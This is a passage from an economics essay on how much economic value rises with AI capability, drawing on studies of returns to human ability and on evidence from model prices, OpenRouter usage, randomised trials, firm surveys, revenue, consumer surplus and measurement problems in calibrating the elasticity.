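Pay can also rise with ability for reasons that have little to do with output. In another part of Kuhle's paper, workers earn some of their income by capturing monopoly profits faster than others. If half of the return to skill comes from this, a 15-point rise in one person's IQ multiplies that person's income by 2.4, but the same rise for everyone multiplies incomes by only 1.5, because nobody gets ahead of anybody else. The slope of pay against ability then overstates what society gains from more ability.

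Schooling and family background account for some of the slope too. When Bastani and colleagues controlled for education, the return to one standard deviation of ability fell from 0.18 to 0.08 log points, and controlling for occupation as well reduced it to 0.03. Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, concludes that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through schooling. The systematic review *Educational and economic returns to cognitive ability in low- and middle-income countries* covers seven studies of individual wages. In three of them, the effect of ability was no longer statistically significant once researchers controlled for schooling.

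These smaller estimates are not necessarily better. If able people learn more at school and that makes them more productive, controlling for schooling removes part of the effect we want to measure. If schooling mainly gives able people a credential, the control removes pay that doesn't reflect higher output. Comparing brothers avoids this problem because it holds much of family background fixed without controlling for schooling. In the Swedish data, this comparison lowers the return only from 0.18 to 0.14. So family background explains a modest part of the link between ability and pay, and the dispute is mostly over whether schooling makes able people more productive or gives them a credential.

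The size of the return also depends on which ability the test measures. Delaney and Devereux (2026), in *The Math-Verbal Divide*, followed about 1.25 million people who took national exams in England at 16. In their early thirties, people at the 75th percentile of mathematical skill earned 29 per cent more than people at the 25th percentile. For verbal skill, the gap was 14 per cent. Verbal skill did more to get people into university, but people strong in it tended to choose subjects that paid less. Averaging the two skills into one index would hide the difference in returns, just as a single C can hide the difference between narrow and broad AI capability.

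The Finnish army also gives conscripts a personality test, with 218 yes-or-no questions on things such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Terviö found that average scores on this test rise with earnings in almost the same way as cognitive scores, including the steepening at the top, although the correlation between the two scores is only 0.41. If able men also tend to be confident and motivated, a study that measures only cognitive ability attributes some of the effect of those traits to ability.

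Inventions are a more direct measure of output than pay, because they are new things that other people can use. Terviö cites work by Philippe Aghion and three co-authors that matches Finnish test scores with patent filings. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score in the visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. The return to ability therefore appears to rise strongly. But this comparison doesn't measure the value of the inventions, and able men may also have had more chance to become inventors through their education.

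### From workers to countries

Comparisons of whole countries could capture benefits that an inventor's own pay leaves out. Coyle, Rindermann and colleagues (2017) tested for rising returns in *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity*. They measured national ability with international student tests such as PISA, and productivity with six indicators: achievement in science and technology, innovation, competitiveness, economic freedom, GDP and wealth. On all six, the effect of ability grew as ability rose, both for a country's average ability and for that of its most able group.

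Some of these indicators are poor measures of output. Economic freedom is a feature of laws and policies, and scientific achievement is closely related to what the student tests measure. Wealth can also raise ability, since rich countries can afford better schools. And a country's GDP per person depends on its institutions, its natural resources and what it learns from its neighbours.

Spillovers between people could make a national estimate higher than an individual one even if causation ran only from ability to output. Suppose a worker's output rises by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in their own skill, and by another 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in the country's average skill, because colleagues and inventors help one another. Comparing workers within the country gives an elasticity of 1, while comparing otherwise identical countries gives 1.3. The second figure would be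 the relevant one for national output, but it applies to AI only if better AI systems benefit others as skilled people do.

The economists Hanushek and Woessmann deal with causation more carefully. They found that immigrants to the United States who had gone to school in a home country with high test scores earned more than immigrants from the same country who had gone to school in America. Countries whose scores improved also tended to grow faster than before. They found that the share of people with basic literacy and the share of high performers had separate effects on growth, and that each effect was larger where the other share was larger.

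That last result is hard to reconcile with a simple curve in which the most able people matter most, because it implies that the value of top talent depends on everyone else's skills. Researchers also disagree on where top talent matters most. Hanushek and Woessmann found that high performers had a larger effect in poorer countries. Altinok and Aydemir (2017) concluded that rich countries should concentrate on producing more highly skilled people, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa would gain more from basic skills.

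### Beyond the human range

Even a perfect estimate from human data would cover only the abilities that people have. The nine-point scale used by the Swedish and Finnish armies is more limited still, because it was designed to put everyone more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in a single top grade.

Able people also gain partly because they get the best equipment and the most demanding work. A brilliant surgeon gets the best operating theatre and the hardest cases. If every surgeon became as good, there would not be enough of either for all of them, so the extra output per surgeon would be smaller than the pay gap suggests. A new AI model is more like every surgeon improving, since all its copies improve at once.

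Dario Amodei's idea of marginal returns to intelligence, which Jones applied to research, concerns which other factors hold back progress once intelligence is very high. The candidates in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) include the speed of experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing experiments that need less data, though not around physical laws. On this view, returns could be low at first and rise later.

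François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, doubts that intelligence itself can keep growing. In March 2026 he described it as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where further gains are tiny once the ball is nearly round. He thinks individual people are not quite at the bound. He also thinks machines would have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but that people can get most of these from notebooks, computers and other tools.

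The economist Noah Smith discusses Chollet's argument and two related ones on his blog, Noahpinion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world tasks have an irreducible error because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better at forecasting things like elections than trained people, especially teams of them. Clifford Sosin argues that reasoning only fills the gaps between known facts. He says this works very well in mathematics and coding, where solutions are easy to check, but that most of what matters depends on complex systems, and learning about those requires contact with the world.

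Chaotic systems illustrate Sosin's point. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate by 40. In such a field, a huge gain in skill lets a forecaster predict only modestly further ahead, however intelligent they are.

Chollet's bound limits how far C can rise, while irreducible error and Amodei's limiting factors reduce θ. Chollet's bound is therefore compatible with a high θ below it. A small improvement near the limit can also be very valuable. Smith describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-making machines, which are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Buyers pay for that last bit of smoothness, which almost no other company can match.

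Smith had suggested a limit like Chollet's a year earlier and still thinks it is possible, but he gives three reasons why AI could greatly raise productivity anyway. One is that people can run ever more copies of an AI system, which would raise output without showing that θ is high. Another is that AI could collect the small tricks that thousands of workers know but have never written down, such as how to refine rare earths cheaply, and use them to improve production faster.

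Smith's third reason challenges Chollet more directly. He thinks some patterns in nature may be too complicated for any person to grasp or explain but regular enough for a machine to use, as human language turned out to be. Teams of people could not find such patterns by sharing notes, because each person would have to simplify what they saw before passing it on. Nobody knows how many such patterns exist, but if there are many, human performance is a poor guide to the limit, and the value of capability could rise again well beyond the human range.

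Smith notes that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. This is some evidence against a bound close to human ability. He also notes that American employment and productivity have changed little so far. Ruxandra Teslo, whom he quotes, blames governance and other frictions, while Chollet's argument would attribute the slow effect to a limit on intelligence itself. Both explanations fit the national statistics, but they predict different results for a company that removes the frictions and then switches to a better model. The switch should raise output if Teslo is right, and barely change it if the older model was already near the limit for that work.

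## Do better AI models create disproportionately more value?

Few companies have run that test in public. Since 2025, though, economists have compared weaker and stronger AI models using prices, usage records, trials and surveys. These comparisons don't measure θ directly, but they give some idea of whether each step in capability is worth more or less than the last.

### What buyers pay for a better model

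If customers pay more than twice as much for a model that is twice as capable, they presumably expect more than twice the benefit. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models and pay by the token. It measured capability with the Intelligence Index, a score out of 100 that the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from eight benchmarks.

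Across 152 models, each extra point was associated with a price about 4 per cent higher. A model that scores 40 would therefore cost 2.2 times as much as one that scores 20, and one that scores 70 would cost 3.9 times as much as one that scores 35. On this scale, buyers pay more than proportionally for capability, and the premium is largest near the top of the scale. The elasticity of price with respect to the score is 0.039 times the score, so it exceeds 1.3 at scores above about 33.

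Demirer and colleagues warn against reading the index this way, because a point gained at 60 may not represent the same improvement as a point gained at 20. The score alone also accounts for only 10 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of price. Prices for models with the same score can differ up to a hundredfold, and open-source models, which anyone can download and host, cost 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same score.

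Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives an example of how much competition affects prices. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1, an early reasoning model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then launched a reasoning model at $0.55. Du also found that models that cost 1 per cent more to train were priced only 0.43 per cent higher. But this estimate comes from 18 models, and developers can spread training costs over many customers, so it is better evidence of how developers recover costs than of what buyers gain.

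Du's other main finding is that prices of economy models halve every 1.1 years while flagship prices show no steady decline. The flagship result is weak evidence of a lasting premium for the best models, because Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million tokens. A model that drops below $5 leaves the group, which keeps the group's prices high regardless of how much buyers value the best models.

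*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the price premium for more capable models changes over time. It matches 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, then runs a hedonic regression of the logarithm of price on capability and month. The month effects capture price changes at a given level of capability, and the coefficient on capability measures the premium for a better model. When the regression is re-estimated over successive 13-month windows, a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

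The premium for the same step in capability has therefore roughly halved. Buyers may value extra capability less than they did, but cheaper rivals would also reduce the premium, even if buyers valued extra capability more.

Zhu's price index points to competition. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year (uncertainty range 10 to 59 per cent). The prices of individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year, because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the index's total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

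Zhu's checks also matter for estimating θ, because an elasticity, like a price index, depends on the distances between models as well as their order. The capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link generations of models, and six of those benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but on one of Zhu's three methods it reduced the estimated fall in prices from 59 to 32 per cent a year.

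Prices per token can also mislead, because newer models often use more tokens per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, much faster than Zhu's index, partly because they followed the cheapest model at each score. But the cost of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. About half of the apparent gain in capability therefore came with higher spending on inference, and an estimate of θ has to count that part as I, not C.

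### Demand elasticities are not θ

Studies of this market also report a price elasticity of demand close to 1, which is easy to confuse with θ. It is the percentage by which purchases change when the price changes by 1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by comparing companies that host the same open-source model at different prices. A host that charged 1 per cent less sold about 1.1 per cent more tokens. Capability doesn't vary in this comparison, so the estimate gives no information about θ.

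In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found that a 1 per cent higher price reduced purchases by 0.78 per cent. The estimate rises to 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the total market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall, with some customers paying high prices for work that has to be right and others switching to cheap models.

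The price elasticity does affect how we should read sales after a better model comes out. Suppose that quality and quantity are interchangeable, as in N = I · C^γ. A token then does C^γ units of work, so at a token price of p each unit of work costs p/C^γ. If ε is the price elasticity of demand for AI work, written as a positive number, customers buy work in proportion to (p/C^γ)^(−ε). Dividing by C^γ gives the number of tokens they need, which is proportional to C^(γ(ε−1)) when p is constant. With γ at 1, doubling capability at an unchanged token price has these effects:

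| ε | Change in tokens sold and in revenue | Change in AI work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | −14% | +72% |
| 1.00 | none | +100% |
| 1.10 | +7% | +114% |

A seller's revenue can therefore fall when its model improves, even though its customers get far more work done. The elasticity for the whole market is probably below 1.1, because customers switch between hosts of the same model more readily than they stop using AI. Flat sales after a release are weak evidence that the new model is worth no more than the old one.

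### Most use stays below the frontier

Flat sales are typical. Demirer and colleagues found that total tokens on OpenRouter grew at about the same pace before and after most major releases in 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use rose almost exactly as much as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model well short of the best, seemed to bring in new demand instead.

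Most customers also chose models weaker than the best available. In December 2025 the top score on the Intelligence Index was above 70, but 90 per cent of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less. The median score was 44, up from 30 in January. Average scores varied by type of work, from 51 for programming and 47 for science to 37 for trivia and 32 for translation.

This suggests that the marginal value of capability is falling in many uses but still high in a few. A year-old model may already have been good enough for translation customers, while programmers kept moving to newer ones. There are also signs of a threshold at the low end. *State of AI* reports that many models priced near zero get little use because they are not quite reliable enough for developers to build on.

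However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and app makers, and people who want the best model may buy it directly from its developer. OpenRouter's customers also have reasons unrelated to quality to stay with an older model. *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, from MIT FutureTech, suggests that testing a new model is expensive and that firms may have built their software around the old one. It also describes research in which fixed costs slow automation, as they do in Banerjee and Singh's model.

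### Trials with successive models

A randomised trial avoids these problems because the experimenter decides who gets which model. In Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions with one of 13 models or with none. They earned $15 for each acceptable task and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

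Access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent. Better models added much less. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8 per cent, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3 per cent. Merali (2024), an earlier trial with 300 translators, found that a tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3 per cent quicker, and that less skilled translators gained much more from larger models than skilled ones.

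Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, under which a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 ECI points (roughly three doublings of the time horizon), let us convert these results into elasticities. They also estimate, from speed-ups that AI engineers report, that each ECI point has raised productivity in AI research by about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code themselves). The implied elasticities of output per hour are:

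| Workers | C proportional to training compute | C measured by time horizon | C = e^ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants, analysts and managers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Translators | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| AI researchers | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

All of these elasticities are far below 1, so extra capability has falling marginal value on each of these scales. But the AI researchers' figure is about 20 times the consultants', and Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that it has been rising recently. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the researchers' figure relies on engineers' self-reports and the other two come from trials.

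The consultants' trial also limited what a better model could do, because participants could only exchange text with it. So the trial couldn't test models that operate software themselves, an ability that has improved a great deal since. Merali found that AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other tools.

The quality of people's work did not improve with better models either, even though the models' own answers did. Merali concludes that people settle for a fixed standard and don't use all that the model offers. The payment rule may have encouraged this, because a grade of 7 earned no more than a grade of 5. Better models might have made more difference for an employer who rewarded excellent work.

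### What laboratories and firms report

Rising value should appear first in AI laboratories, because much of their work is coding and they use the newest models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. The October rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to customers.

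Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but it doesn't double research output, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, people still do the rest, and someone has to check the results. The rate could double only once more before reaching 100%, so it will level off however valuable the next models are.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of America's central bank, estimates that American firms expect to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in all of 2026. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and has investors' money to spend, but a gap this large also suggests that capability is worth far more in some jobs than in most.

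Most firms report small effects or none. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and about nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm so far. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to employment records. By late 2024 most employers encouraged chatbot use, but the economic effects were minimal.

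In a more recent survey, American finance chiefs reported larger gains. They credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025 and expected 3.0 per cent in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and find that the gains come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

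These figures can give an elasticity above 1, but it is the elasticity of the productivity gain, not of output, with respect to spending. The Atlanta Fed's estimate of spending per employee rises 52 per cent, from $1,358 in 2025 to $2,068 in 2026, while the finance chiefs' productivity gain rises 67 per cent. The ratio of the logarithms is 1.2. If both gains are measured against the same firm without AI, output per worker rises by only about 1.2 per cent from 2025 to 2026, and the elasticity of output with respect to spending is about 0.03. The 2026 figures are forecasts, and the two sources may not describe the same firms.

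The surveys are therefore consistent with growing gains, but they can't separate the effect of better models from that of wider use of the same ones. National statistics have the same limitation. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, the economist Alex Imas wrote in March 2026 that the newest figures had begun to show signs of gains from AI that he had not seen in earlier data.

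### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost any other measure of AI's value. Stanford HAI, a university institute that publishes an annual AI index, describes the growth as historically fast, alongside record spending on computing. Azeem Azhar, in an interview on the podcast Excess Returns, put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026, and at an annual rate of $175 billion in June. If growth was steady, these figures imply that spending rose about 2.7-fold over the year.

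Capability rose over the same period, but so did the number of customers, the number of tasks each gives to AI, and the amount companies spend on selling it. These increases would inflate an estimate of θ based on revenue. Falling prices would lower the estimate, because they hold revenue down while customers' benefits grow.

OpenAI's recent figures illustrate both problems. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Yet Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI had released a stronger flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Those two months alone would imply an elasticity near zero, while growth over the preceding year would imply a large one.

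Neither figure is a good estimate. Two weeks is too short for a new model to affect sales much, and a company can lose customers to a rival while total demand for capability is rising. On OpenRouter, Google, Anthropic and xAI each held the largest share of use at some point in 2025. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web, so investors were paying for part of what its customers used. Revenue would probably grow more slowly if prices had to cover all the costs.

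Long-term interest rates also reflect what investors expect from better models. If investors think a new model makes much faster growth likely, these rates should rise, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. MIT FutureTech describes research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term bonds consistently fell after major releases up to September 2025. Investors seem to have lowered their expectations of AI after each release, though they may have been wrong to do so.

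### What users would accept to go without

Many people use AI for free, so revenue leaves out much of its value to them. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this surplus by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. The share who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve up to $500 is the average value of a month's access.

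| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

With the same number of users, the higher value per user would have added $31 billion to the total. New users at the old value per user would have added about $20 billion, and the remaining $5 billion comes from the two increases combined. More than half of the growth therefore came from people valuing AI more than they had eight months earlier. Better models may be the reason, but people also learn to use a tool and come to rely on it.

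According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, value per user stopped rising over the next four months and fell slightly. Total surplus still grew, reaching $183 billion in July 2026, but all of the net growth came from new users. Models were still improving, so value per user should have kept rising if it depended mainly on capability. The new users may have valued AI less than the early ones did, which would lower the average even if nobody's own valuation fell. The surveys cover only about 1,500 to 2,000 people each, so the small change could also be chance.

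Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that modest differences in capability matter little to the typical user. The gap between the average and the median shows that a minority of users account for most of the surplus, and 12 per cent refused even $500 to give up access. Any rising returns to capability among consumers are more likely to be found in that minority.

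*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) comes closest to isolating capability. The data come from LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The models are anonymous, so marketing and brand can't affect the votes. Caoui estimated how much users value each feature of an answer, then calculated what the models on the market in July 2024 and July 2025 would be worth to the same users. The surplus per user rose by 38 to 54 per cent, depending on whether people use one developer's models or pick the best for each request.

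Model intelligence accounted for 61 per cent of that gain for the average user, and tone, readability and formatting for the rest. In coding, intelligence accounted for 71 per cent. Better capability therefore raised the value of AI to the average user by roughly a quarter to a third in a year. METR's time horizon for the best models more than doubled over the same period, so the elasticity of surplus with respect to the time horizon was no more than about 0.4. This is far below 1.3, but it is based on votes on single replies, which measure how much people like the answers and can't capture the value of a model becoming able to finish a whole project.

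## Why is the elasticity so hard to calibrate?

Calibrating the elasticity, θ, means choosing its value from outside evidence, but that value depends on how capability is measured. Caoui's votes imply an elasticity of at most about 0.4 if capability is measured by the time horizon, but would imply less than 0.06 if it is measured as e raised to the power of ECI. Neither figure is wrong, because a one per cent increase in capability means something different under each measure. The measure therefore has to be chosen before the evidence can be used to calibrate θ.

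### The value depends on the measure

Suppose output is Y = C^θ · F(K, L), and an analyst replaces C with C' = C^k. Output is then C'^(θ/k) · F(K, L), so the elasticity becomes θ/k. If k is 2, a θ of 1.3 turns into 0.65. Both equations predict the same output from the same AI models, but the marginal value of capability rises with C in the first and falls with C' in the second.

The common measures of capability are related in roughly this way. By the earlier conversions from Epoch AI and Cunningham and colleagues, one doubling of the time horizon is worth about 5 ECI points and a tenfold increase in training compute about 15. Take an economy in which θ is 1.3 when C is the time horizon. On the other measures, the same economy has these elasticities:

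| Measure of capability | θ |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1.3 |
| Training compute | 1.17 |
| e^ECI | 0.18 |
| ECI itself, at a score of 130 | 23 |
| ECI itself, at a score of 150 | 27 |

The last two figures depend on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150 and kept each point the same size, θ at GPT-5 would be 9. Taking the exponential of the score removes that problem, but θ still depends on the size of a point. The original fit by Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65, and the time horizon grew in proportion to e^(3.69 × score). If C is e raised to that score, θ is 4.8.

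Multiplying θ by the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute gives 1.17 for every measure in the table, because the product is the elasticity of output with respect to compute, which does not depend on how capability is measured. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the same property when they multiply elasticities around a feedback loop.

Measuring capability by training compute alone ignores improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that better algorithms make training about 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. If output rises by 20 per cent a year, θ is 0.12 with respect to raw compute, 0.07 after counting a threefold gain from algorithms, and 0.05 after counting a tenfold gain.

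Switching between measures that aren't powers of one another changes the shape of the curve as well as its slope. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmark designers choose which tasks to include. If many tasks have similar difficulty, a small improvement in a model produces a large jump in its score.

### Altman's claim

In *Three Observations*, a 2025 blog post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argues that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

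If intelligence z is the logarithm of resources R, and value grows exponentially with intelligence, then value equals e^(b·z) = e^(b·ln R) = R^b for some constant b. Value is therefore a power of resources, with a constant elasticity of b. Nothing in the claim so far requires b to be above 1, so returns to resources could still be diminishing.

Value that is strictly super-exponential needs an elasticity that keeps rising. The table compares e^(0.5z) with e^(0.5z + 0.05z²), a simple super-exponential curve:

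| Resources | Intelligence (z) | Exponential value | Super-exponential value | Elasticity of super-exponential value with respect to resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 29 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 | 344 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 6,950 | 1.42 |

The difference matters for Altman's conclusion about investment. If resources triple every year and b is 0.5, value grows only 1.7-fold a year, so costs eventually overtake it. Value can keep pace with exponentially growing investment only if the elasticity is at least 1. Altman also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which would let value keep up for longer. A constant elasticity of 1.3 with respect to resources would justify the investment, but it is a weaker claim than Altman's.

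Altman gives no data on value, and people's impressions of a model's intelligence can't tell us its value. An essay quoted by Noahpinion calls Anthropic's Fable 5 "incremental" but also says it writes excellent code. If intelligence is the logarithm of the resources used, a model that took ten times the resources should seem only one step smarter, whether its value has risen 3-fold or 30-fold.

### What spending can reveal

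Cost shares are attractive because they need only one year of accounts. They rest on the rule that a cost-minimising firm's spending on each input is proportional to the input's marginal product times its quantity. If the firm makes output Y from inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, the cost share of input i is therefore:

Sᵢ = (∂Y/∂Xᵢ · Xᵢ) / Σⱼ (∂Y/∂Xⱼ · Xⱼ)

Under constant returns to scale, the sum in the denominator equals Y, so an input's share equals its output elasticity. If doubling every input multiplied output by 2^1.2, the sum would be 1.2 · Y and each elasticity would be 1.2 times the input's share. Cunningham and colleagues can safely assume constant returns because they apply the identity to an index of research effort, which has no natural unit. An economist studying GDP can't safely assume this, because GDP does have a natural unit.

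For AI, θ is the inference share times γ, so any error in γ causes a proportional error in θ. Cunningham and colleagues calculate their range for γ by dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) apply the method to AI research in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treating computing power and researchers as the inputs. From the share of value added that American research organisations spend on payroll, they infer an elasticity of 0.20 for computing. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives capital an elasticity of 0.45.

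Douglas and Verstyuk then check the elasticity of 0.20 against historical growth rates. Computing resources double about every two years and the output of papers and patents about every ten, which is consistent with that elasticity. But the doubling time for their benchmark measures is 2.5 to 3 years. Attributing all of that growth to computing would give an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8.

They suspect that their series understates the computing power going into AI. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. They also warn that a few decades of annual data are a small sample, especially since each year resembles the last.

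AI's cost share in the wider economy is itself hard to measure. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues explain in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that national accounts treat AI a firm rents through the cloud as a purchased service rather than as capital. Investment is also concentrated in a few developers of leading models, so the aggregate share mostly reflects how those companies operate. Even a correct share would understate the long-run response to cheaper AI while firms are still redesigning their processes and retraining staff to use it fully.

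### When everything rises together

An alternative is to regress the logarithm of output on the logarithm of capability, using several years of data. The slope equals θ if nothing else that affects output moves with capability. But as models improve, prices fall and more firms adopt AI.

Suppose that the true θ for AI-assisted work is 0.5 and that capability doubles every year. The number of firms using AI also grows, by 74 per cent a year, and each new firm adds as much output as an existing one:

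| Year | Capability | Firms using AI | Output of AI-assisted work | Output if adoption had stayed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 17% | 246 | 141 |
| 2 | 4 | 30% | 606 | 200 |
| 3 | 8 | 53% | 1,493 | 283 |

An analyst who regresses output on capability gets a slope of exactly 1.3, with a perfect fit. Rising adoption accounts for 0.8 of that slope. After one more year at this pace, 92 per cent of firms use AI, so adoption can rise little further. The measured slope then falls towards 0.5, and the analyst might conclude that better models have suddenly become less valuable.

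Adding adoption to the regression doesn't help here because both series grow at constant rates. Any pair of elasticities in which θ plus 0.8 times the adoption elasticity equals 1.3 fits the data equally well. Real data are close to this case. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Any two such series form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, even if neither affects the other.

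A change in the pace of capability growth would be more informative. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If output growth had sped up at the same time, that would suggest capability affects output. But reasoning models also use more inference compute per answer, so C and I rose together.

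Lags can also bias the estimate. If output takes two years to respond and capability grows steadily, the estimated slope is still correct, because the delay only shifts the line. But suppose θ is 0.5 and capability goes from doubling every year to quadrupling every year. For the next two years, output keeps growing at its old rate of 41 per cent a year, so the slope over that period is 0.25. Regressions are therefore most likely to understate θ when AI progress speeds up.

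### What growth accounting leaves over

Growth accounting counts AI's contribution as part of total factor productivity, the output growth not explained by growth in capital and labor. This remainder also includes the effects of better management and new medicines, as well as measurement error, so estimating θ from it requires deciding how much of it came from AI.

Small errors in how much GDP growth is attributed to AI have a large effect on θ. If ECI rises by 14 points a year, the time horizon grows about sevenfold annually. If AI then raises GDP by 0.5 per cent in a year, θ for GDP is 0.0026, and if it raises GDP by 1 per cent, θ is 0.005. Jones and Tonetti put total productivity growth in American private business at 1.2 per cent a year on average, so national statistics could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point.

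Another option is to measure the growth of AI as an input directly, but the result depends on how analysts adjust for quality. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. To convert inference spending into a quantity of AI work, they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and correct for answers getting longer. The resulting price falls by 94 per cent a year, so inference output grows about 39-fold a year.

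Zhu's price index, which covers a later period and uses posted prices for all the models in its data, falls by about 40 per cent a year. With that index, the same growth in spending would mean that AI work grows only about fourfold a year. Growth accounting weights each input's growth by its cost share. If inference makes up 0.5 per cent of an economy's costs, this method would attribute 1.8 percentage points of annual growth to AI using Korinek and McKelvey's price, and 0.7 using Zhu's.

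Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how closely gains on benchmarks track economic value. They also describe how official statistics can understate that value. The American consumer price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones. Statisticians could make similar errors with AI, especially when it improves the quality of a service without changing its price. GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from free chatbots. Both problems would make θ look too low.

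### Randomising access to better models

Merali's trials are the cleanest evidence so far because random assignment removes the effect of adoption. But the organisation around the workers stays the same in such trials.

A longer trial could give firms time to reorganise, but at 14 ECI points a year, models' time horizon doubles about every four months. By the end of a one-year trial, both groups would be using models that most competitors had replaced, and many firms would refuse to keep staff on older models for that long.

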